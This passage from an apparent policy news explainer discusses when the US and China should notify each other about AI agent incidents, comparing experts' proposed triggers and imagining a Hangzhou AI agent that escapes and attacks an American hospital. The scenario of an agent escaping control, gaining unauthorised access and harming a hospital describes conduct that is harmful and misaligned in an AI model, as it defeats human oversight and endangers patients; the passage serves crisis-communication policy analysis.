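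The experts VOA interviewed suggested several triggers. Triolo thought a likely one would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said communication should quickly reach both leaders if an incident affected nuclear command systems.

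Triolo's trigger would bring news sooner, because an intrusion can come hours or days before serious harm. It would also produce more messages, including some about minor faults, and each could reveal something about a company's technology or a country's defences. Chan's trigger would protect more secrets but would often leave the other country to discover the problem itself. A workable agreement might have technical staff contact each other at Triolo's lower threshold, and leaders call each other only about attacks on systems such as nuclear command.

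If the Hangzhou agent also broke into an American hospital, Beijing could send Washington a quick message explaining that the attack was an accident and how to stop it. But under the domestic deadlines, the national CAC might not hear from Zhejiang until eight hours after the agent escaped. By then, American investigators might have traced the attack to China and begun to treat it as deliberate.
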